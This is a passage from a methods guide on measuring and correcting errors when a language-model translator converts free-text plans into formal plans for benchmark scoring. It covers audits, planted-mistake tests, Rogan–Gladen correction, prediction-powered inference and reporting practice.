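If the evaluator sampled some domains or lengths more heavily than others, the same correction applies to each group. The evaluator has to add up the estimated counts across groups before dividing.

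The estimate of $\alpha$ is very uncertain for a strong model, because the model writes few bad plans and a handful of extra repairs changes $\alpha$ a lot. For example, one error in 100 checked passes is consistent with an error rate of 5.4%, which would mean 49 bad plans among the 900 passes and an $\alpha$ of 38%. The planted-mistake test helps here because the evaluator can make as many bad plans as necessary.

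The agreement rate in an audit depends partly on how the verdicts were sampled. Gui and colleagues read 100 of their language-model judge's verdicts on whether a formal proof matched the original, half of them acceptances and half rejections, and agreed with 90. The judge's accuracy across the full experiment could be higher or lower than 90%, depending on how many proofs it accepted and which kind of verdict was wrong more often.

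### A second translator

People can read only a sample of the answers, but a second translator can process all of them, and someone can then read each answer for which the two formal plans differ. If the translators made independent errors on 2% and 3% of answers, both would be wrong on only 0.06%, and even then their plans would usually differ because they had made different errors.

Two capable language models are unlikely to repair plans independently. If a plan obviously lacks one step, both may add it. A strict rule-based parser is a better check for repairs because it can't use knowledge of the problem. It will return nothing for many answers, but if the two translations differ on a line it does recognise, the language model is probably wrong. The evaluator should also read some answers on which the translators agree, to look for shared errors.

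Running the same translator again is a weaker check. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* describes running GPT-5-mini as a judge three times on the same plans to measure its uncertainty. Like AutoPlanBench's five runs, this doesn't reveal errors the model makes every time.

### Design choices that limit repair

If a translator repairs too many planted mistakes, the evaluator can change what it receives and what it has to return.

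**The translator should not see the starting state or the goal.** AutoPlanBench already withholds both, and Gui and colleagues' results suggest that this helps. In their tests, models followed edits to the theorem much more often than edits to the proof, which suggests that they fit the proof to the theorem. On the competition problems, for example, ProofBridge kept 79% of number edits in the theorem and 39% of those in the proof.

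A translator that is given less information has to guess at ambiguous phrases. One solution is to have it write a neutral action such as `(lift C)` and let a short program choose between `pick-up` and `unstack` based on the current state. The program can't add steps, but someone has to write it for each domain. Withholding information also isn't complete protection, because the model under test often restates the goal in its answer.

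**Translating line by line** prevents the translator from detecting that a later step depends on a missing one, but it also means the translator can't tell what "it" refers to in "put it on B" or recognise that a later sentence cancels an earlier draft. The evaluator can supply the preceding lines as context, but this gives the translator more information it could use to repair the plan. The method also needs one model call per line instead of one per plan.

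One way to validate a translator is to **require a quotation for every action**. The translator copies the words that support each action, and a program checks that those words appear in the answer. An invented step then has no quotation of its own. Rovai and Rovai linked every rule in their formal version of the medical rules to the source text, which exposed errors in an earlier version, including three wrong rows from one table.

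The translator can still attach a genuine quotation to a wrong action. It could quote "Stack B on A" but write `(stack A B)`, or reuse the quotation "Put A on B" to support `(unstack C A)`. A program can catch the second error by checking that the quotation names the block that moves, although pronouns will cause false alarms. Quotations also make the output longer and give the translator more text to copy incorrectly.

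**Allow "cannot translate".** Without this option, a translator has to invent something for a forbidden move. But having the option doesn't mean that a model will use it. These are Rovai and Rovai's results for the 13 cases that no medical grade covered, with the instruction to apply the text literally:

| Model | Correctly answered "none" (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 1 |
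| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with reasoning | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 13 |

The wording of the prompt mattered for the stronger models. In 27 other cases, two or more grades applied, so the correct answer was "several". Sonnet 5.5 wrongly chose a single grade in 9 of these when told to read literally and in 18 when told to act as an experienced screener. Opus 5.5 did so in 6 with the literal prompt and 13 with the screener prompt. A prompt that asks for an exact transcription should therefore be safer than one that tells the translator to act as a planning expert.

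However, a cautious translator will reject some good plans with unusual wording, which raises $\beta$. The software must also keep "cannot translate" separate from an empty plan, because an evaluation that treats inaction as an answer can give credit for doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The tasks it passed were deliberately impossible, and the correct outcome was to change nothing.

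Any of these changes can introduce new errors, so the evaluator should repeat the round-trip and planted-mistake tests after each one. The same applies to a new version of the translating model.

### What published guidance asks for

The planning literature contains more advice on validators than on translators. In the 2026 version of their paper, Katz and colleagues recommend using deterministic validators instead of language-model judges and keeping validation code separate from the system that produces the plans. They also suggest reporting results for each stage when a benchmark mixes several skills, such as language understanding and planning. In a poster, Katz and colleagues add that researchers should report retries and repairs. None of these recommendations specifically covers testing a plan translator.

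The closest guidance comes from Bean and colleagues, whose checklist tells researchers to validate automated parsing for "accuracy, consistency and bias", and to validate any language model they use to parse responses. Zhu and colleagues ask for evidence that a language-model judge is accurate, consistent with itself and in agreement with people. A translator's errors affect the score in much the same way as a judge's.

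| Part of the procedure | Basis in published guidance |
|---|---|
| Round-trip test | No direct request; adapted from research on translating logic |
| Planted mistakes | No direct request; adapted from research on translating proofs |
| Human audit | Bean and colleagues ask for accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues for agreement with people |
| Blind annotators and rules for unclear plans | Inferred from the ways in which translations can go wrong |
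| Separate samples by verdict, model, domain and length | Inferred, though checking for bias requires a comparison between models |
| Second translator | Related to the requests for consistency, but inferred |
| Limits on what the translator receives and returns | Inferred from the experiments on repair |

Zhu and colleagues also recommend sampling and uncertainty estimates when an evaluator can't remove a flaw completely. They applied their checklist to ten well-known agent benchmarks and found shortcomings in the reporting of all ten. One of them, WebArena, used a language-model judge without testing its accuracy, and the judge accepted empty replies as correct on some tasks.

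## How to report translation error

An audit helps readers only if the evaluator publishes its results next to the score. Benchmark papers rarely report even basic statistics. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a review of more than 400 papers, of which only 16% reported any.

### What a results table needs

For each model under test, the table should give:

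- the score with the translator, labelled as raw or corrected
- the score with a strict rule-based parser
- the number of unparsed outputs, for the translator and for the strict parser
- $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with the number of plans checked and the number of errors found
- the translator's name, exact version, prompt and settings

If a model scores 58% with a language-model translator and 49% with fixed patterns, at least nine percentage points depend on the translator. The evaluator should read the extra passes, because some will be good plans in unusual wording, but others may be flawed plans that the translator repaired. The evaluator must keep these results separate from the random audit, or the estimate of $\alpha$ will be too high.

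A report should count unparsed outputs separately because the score doesn't distinguish them from bad plans. In the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, fixed patterns couldn't parse more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's answers to open-ended maths problems. A reader who saw only the score might conclude that the model was bad at maths.

When reporting the prompt and settings, the evaluator should include what information the translator received and whether it could retry. Arawjo also asks researchers to report how they chose the answers for human checking, who the annotators were and how often they agreed. The audited answers must not be ones the evaluator used to improve the prompt. If someone reads 20 mistranslations and rewrites the prompt to fix them, the error rate will fall further on those answers than on new ones.

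### Why readers need the texts and the translations

A reader needs both the original text and the formal plan to check a translation, so the JSON that Xie and colleagues printed for the Oakland trip wasn't enough on its own.

If the evaluator publishes only the free-text plans, readers have to translate them again, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model by then. Even an unchanged model at temperature 0 can give different output, for example because of how the provider groups requests, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This guidance, from a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to keep full logs of both the model under test and any model that judges it, and to record the versions, provider, prompt templates and code. The same advice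 makes sense for a translator.

The annotators' faithful translations are also worth publishing, because they don't depend on the translator. An evaluator who switches translators can run the new one on the same texts and automatically compare its output with the annotators' translations, without paying anyone to read the plans again.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows both error rates can work backwards from the measured score to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is. The formula for the measured score, $S = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha$, can be rewritten as

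$$S = \alpha + p(1 - \alpha - \beta).$$

Subtracting $\alpha$ and dividing by the bracket gives

$$p = \frac{S - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}.$$

With $S = 0.578$, $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.05$, this is $0.558/0.93 = 0.60$, the true score in the earlier example.

The formula rescales the score. With this translator, scores would range from 0.02 for a model that never wrote a good plan to 0.95 for one that always did. A score of 0.578 is 60% of the way up that range.

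### The margin of error

The corrected score is less certain than the raw one because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are themselves estimates. Suppose the evaluation has $n$ problems, and the annotators checked $m_\alpha$ bad plans and $m_\beta$ good ones. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance from the original 1978 paper, which in this notation is

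$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{S(1-S)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m_\alpha} + p^2\,\dfrac{\beta(1-\beta)}{m_\beta}}{(1-\alpha-\beta)^2}.$$

For 600 problems and 100 audited plans of each kind, the three terms in the numerator are 0.000407, 0.000031 and 0.000171. Dividing their sum by $0.93^2$ gives a variance of 0.000704 and a standard error of 0.0265. The 95% margin is therefore 5.2 points, compared with 4.0 points for the raw score.

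An evaluator who treated the error rates as exact would report a margin of 4.2 points, which is too small. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticised the same practice in COVID-19 surveys.

Adding more test problems would reduce the margin in this example, but never below 3.0 points. To get below that, the evaluator would have to audit more plans.

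The formula also fails when the annotators find no errors, because it then treats an error rate of zero as certain, although 100 checks without an error are consistent with a rate of 3%. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that, among other changes, adds one error and one correct result to each group of audited answers. In the running example, this adjustment widens the margin from 5.2 to 5.5 points. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of interval on about a million simulated data sets in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. It contained the true value about as often as it should, while the traditional intervals contained it too rarely.

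"Of each kind" here means good and bad plans, which the annotators can't identify in advance. An audit that samples by verdict, as recommended earlier, has a simpler formula. With $f$ and $g$ again standing for the shares of audited passes and failures that got the wrong verdict,

$$p = (1-f)S + g(1-S).$$

This gives the same estimate as the Rogan–Gladen formula with reweighted error rates, but the variance is different:

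$$\mathrm{Var}(p) \approx (1-f-g)^2\,\frac{S(1-S)}{n} + S^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_P} + (1-S)^2\,\frac{g(1-g)}{m_F},$$

where $m_P$ and $m_F$ are the numbers of passes and failures that the annotators read. With 100 of each, the margin in the running example is about 4.4 points.

The margin of error on the difference between two models' scores is larger than the margin on either score. If each corrected score has a margin of 5.2 points and their errors are independent, the difference has a margin of 7.4 points. Testing both models on the same problems usually reduces this margin, provided the calculation pairs the two results for each problem.

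### When the correction fails

The formula can give a badly wrong answer if the error rates were measured on another model's plans. In the earlier example, model B was two points better than model A but scored three points lower because the translator ruined more of its plans. If the evaluator audits only A's plans and uses that error rate for both models, the corrected scores are 80.0% for A and 77.0% for B, so A still appears to be better.

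Correcting scores with borrowed error rates can even increase the error. In Fiedler's biology comparison, one grader wrongly put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Separate error rates for each model gave a difference close to zero, but the interval, from −63.5 to +52.8 points, was too wide to be useful. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting $1-\alpha-\beta$ for each model, and the difference between the two values with a confidence interval. If that interval excludes zero, the models should not share error rates.

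Borrowing $\beta$ from another domain or plan length causes the same problem. In the earlier example, a model that solved 90% of problems scored 74% on 40-step plans. If the evaluator measured $\beta$ on ten-step plans and got 5%, the correction raises the score only to 78%.

The correction also fails when $\alpha + \beta$ is close to 1. At exactly 1, good and bad plans pass at the same rate, so the score contains no information about $p$ and the denominator is zero. Below 1, dividing by $1-\alpha-\beta$ widens the margin of error, doubling it at $\alpha+\beta = 0.5$ and multiplying it by ten at 0.9. The sum should be far below these values when a capable language model does the translation, but it might not be when a strict parser does. If the parser can't parse 60% of a model's good plans, the corrected score's margin is at least 2.5 times as wide as the raw score's.

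The estimate of $\alpha$ matters most for a model that fails nearly every problem. If an audit of GPT-4-Turbo's 0.6% score on TravelPlanner had put $\alpha$ at 1%, the corrected score would have been negative. Researchers usually set a negative score to zero, which is a possible value but hides the inconsistency between the original score and the estimated error rate. Either the estimate of $\alpha$ is off by chance or the audited plans differ from the ones in the evaluation.

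Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of how uncertain such estimates can be. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the false positive rate, because the validation study had included only 32 people without HIV. Similarly, an evaluator of a weak model needs to audit many bad plans to estimate the false positive rate precisely.

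### Reporting a range

An evaluator who can't audit the translations can at least show how much the unparsed outputs could change the score, by counting them all first as failures and then as successes. If 340 of 600 answers pass, 230 fail and 30 are unparsed, the score is between 56.7% and 61.7%.

This range accounts only for unparsed outputs, but the translator may also have made errors in the plans it returned. In the experiment by Ramani and colleagues, counting all unparsed translations as invalid, then all as valid, would give a range of about 50.6% to 57.5%. The true share of valid plans was 57.6%, slightly above this range, because the program also rejected some valid plans whose translations it could parse.

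The range is narrow enough to be useful only if few outputs are unparsed. If 60% of a model's outputs were unparsed, the range would be 60 points wide, and the evaluator would have to read a sample of those outputs or use a better translator.

Without an audit, an evaluator can also calculate the corrected score under a range of plausible error rates, as Edwards and colleagues suggest. If the measured score is 57.8%, $\alpha$ is at most 5% and $\beta$ is at most 10%, the true score is between 55.6% (when $\alpha$ is 5% and $\beta$ is zero) and 64.2% (when $\alpha$ is zero and $\beta$ is 10%). The evaluator should state where the 5% and 10% limits came from, because the range depends on them.

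### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator can estimate the average error of the verdicts directly and subtract it, instead of estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a method based on this idea, called prediction-powered inference, for scientific data sets in which a machine-learning model supplies most of the values (*Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023). The method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the model works.

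Suppose 57.8% of 1,000 unaudited answers pass, and annotators check another 200 answers that the evaluator picked at random. They find 120 good plans, of which 6 failed, and 80 bad plans, of which 2 passed. The verdicts on these 200 answers therefore understate the score by $(6-2)/200$, or 2 points. Adding this to 57.8% gives a corrected score of 59.8%.

Plain prediction-powered inference can be less precise than the human-checked sample alone if the automatic verdicts are poor. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight $\lambda$:

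$$p = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(S_{\text{rest}} - S_{\text{audit}}).$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share of audited plans that are good, $S_{\text{audit}}$ is the share of audited plans that passed, and $S_{\text{rest}}$ is the share of the other plans that passed. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the plain version, and with $\lambda = 0$ the estimate doesn't use the automatic verdicts. The software chooses the $\lambda$ that makes the interval narrowest. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the verdicts are biased.

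These are the results of each method for the 1,200 answers in the example:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score on 1,000 answers | 57.8% | 3.1 points |
| 200 audited answers only | 60.0% | 6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 59.8% | 4.4 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 59.8% | 4.1 points |
| PPI++ | 59.8% | 3.7 points |

The raw score has the smallest margin of error, but that margin doesn't account for the score's bias. With PPI++, checking 200 plans gives about the same precision as checking 670 plans and ignoring the automatic verdicts.

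The choice of correction matters little here because the translator is accurate, but it matters much more for poor judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, where $\alpha + \beta$ was between 0.54 and 0.86. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, while the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

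Lee and colleagues emphasise that Rogan–Gladen still works if the audit contains a different mix of good and bad plans from the evaluation, as long as the translator's error rates on good plans and on bad plans are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference instead needs a random sample of the model's own answers, or weights that correct for how the evaluator sampled them. Suppose a model solves 5% of problems, with $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.05$ as before. Its raw score is 6.65%, which is 1.65 points too high. In an audit of equal numbers of good and bad plans, the verdicts would be 1.5 points too low on average, so prediction-powered inference without those weights would raise the score to 8.15%.

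Other recent methods suit narrower purposes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the score and error rates together and adds limits on how bad the judge can be. The method helps most when human labels are few, but it introduces a small bias. For a translator, the limits could come from tests with planted mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a model meets a required standard, while controlling the risk of passing a model that doesn't. It would suit a claim such as "this model solves at least 80% of delivery problems".

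### What carries over from judges to translators

The same mathematics applies here, and so does Arawjo's warning that strong agreement with people is no reason to skip the correction. Arawjo measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In one simulation, a judge with an agreement of 0.81 still led to false claims of a difference in about 37% of tests, when the rate should have been 5%. The translator in the running example would have an agreement of 0.92, but the raw score is still 2.2 points too low.

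Arawjo's advice on sample size applies less well to translation. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, which may be enough for judges that make frequent mistakes. But the example translator gives a wrong verdict on only 3.8% of answers, so about 31% of random samples of 30 would contain no errors. With such a sample, plain prediction-powered inference would leave the score unchanged. When annotators find no disagreement, Arawjo suggests adding one artificial false positive and one artificial false negative and reporting that they were added, but a larger audit is better.

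The methods also treat human labels as ground truth. Two evaluators who use different annotation rules could get different corrected values for the same score, so the report should state the rules.

All the margins above also assume that errors are independent. If the software reuses stored translations, the evaluator should count the distinct texts in the audit and group answers that share a translation when calculating the interval.

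### A complete report

A full report for one model can fit in a paragraph. All the names and numbers in this one are invented.

> This example is invented. Model A passed 347 of 600 Blocksworld problems, a raw score of 57.8%, with Translator T, version 2.1, at temperature 0. The translator received the answer and the lists of actions and objects, but not the starting state or the goal, and could not retry. It returned no plan for 18 answers, which count as failures. Counting them as successes would give 60.8%. With a strict parser, which could not parse 104 answers, Model A passed 291 problems (48.5%). Two annotators, who did not know the verdicts, checked 100 random passes and 100 random failures from Model A. They found that one pass should have failed and seven failures should have passed. After reweighting, the estimated share of wrong answers that passed (α) is 1.5% (95% interval roughly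 0 to 7.4%), and the estimated share of correct answers that failed (β) is 4.9% (roughly 2.1% to 9.3%). The corrected score is 60.2% (55.9% to 64.6%, including uncertainty from the annotators' check). In a separate test, the translator repaired 3 of 100 planted mistakes. The developers tuned its prompt on 60 other answers. The data release contains the prompt, the annotation rules, and every answer, formal plan, verdict and human correction.
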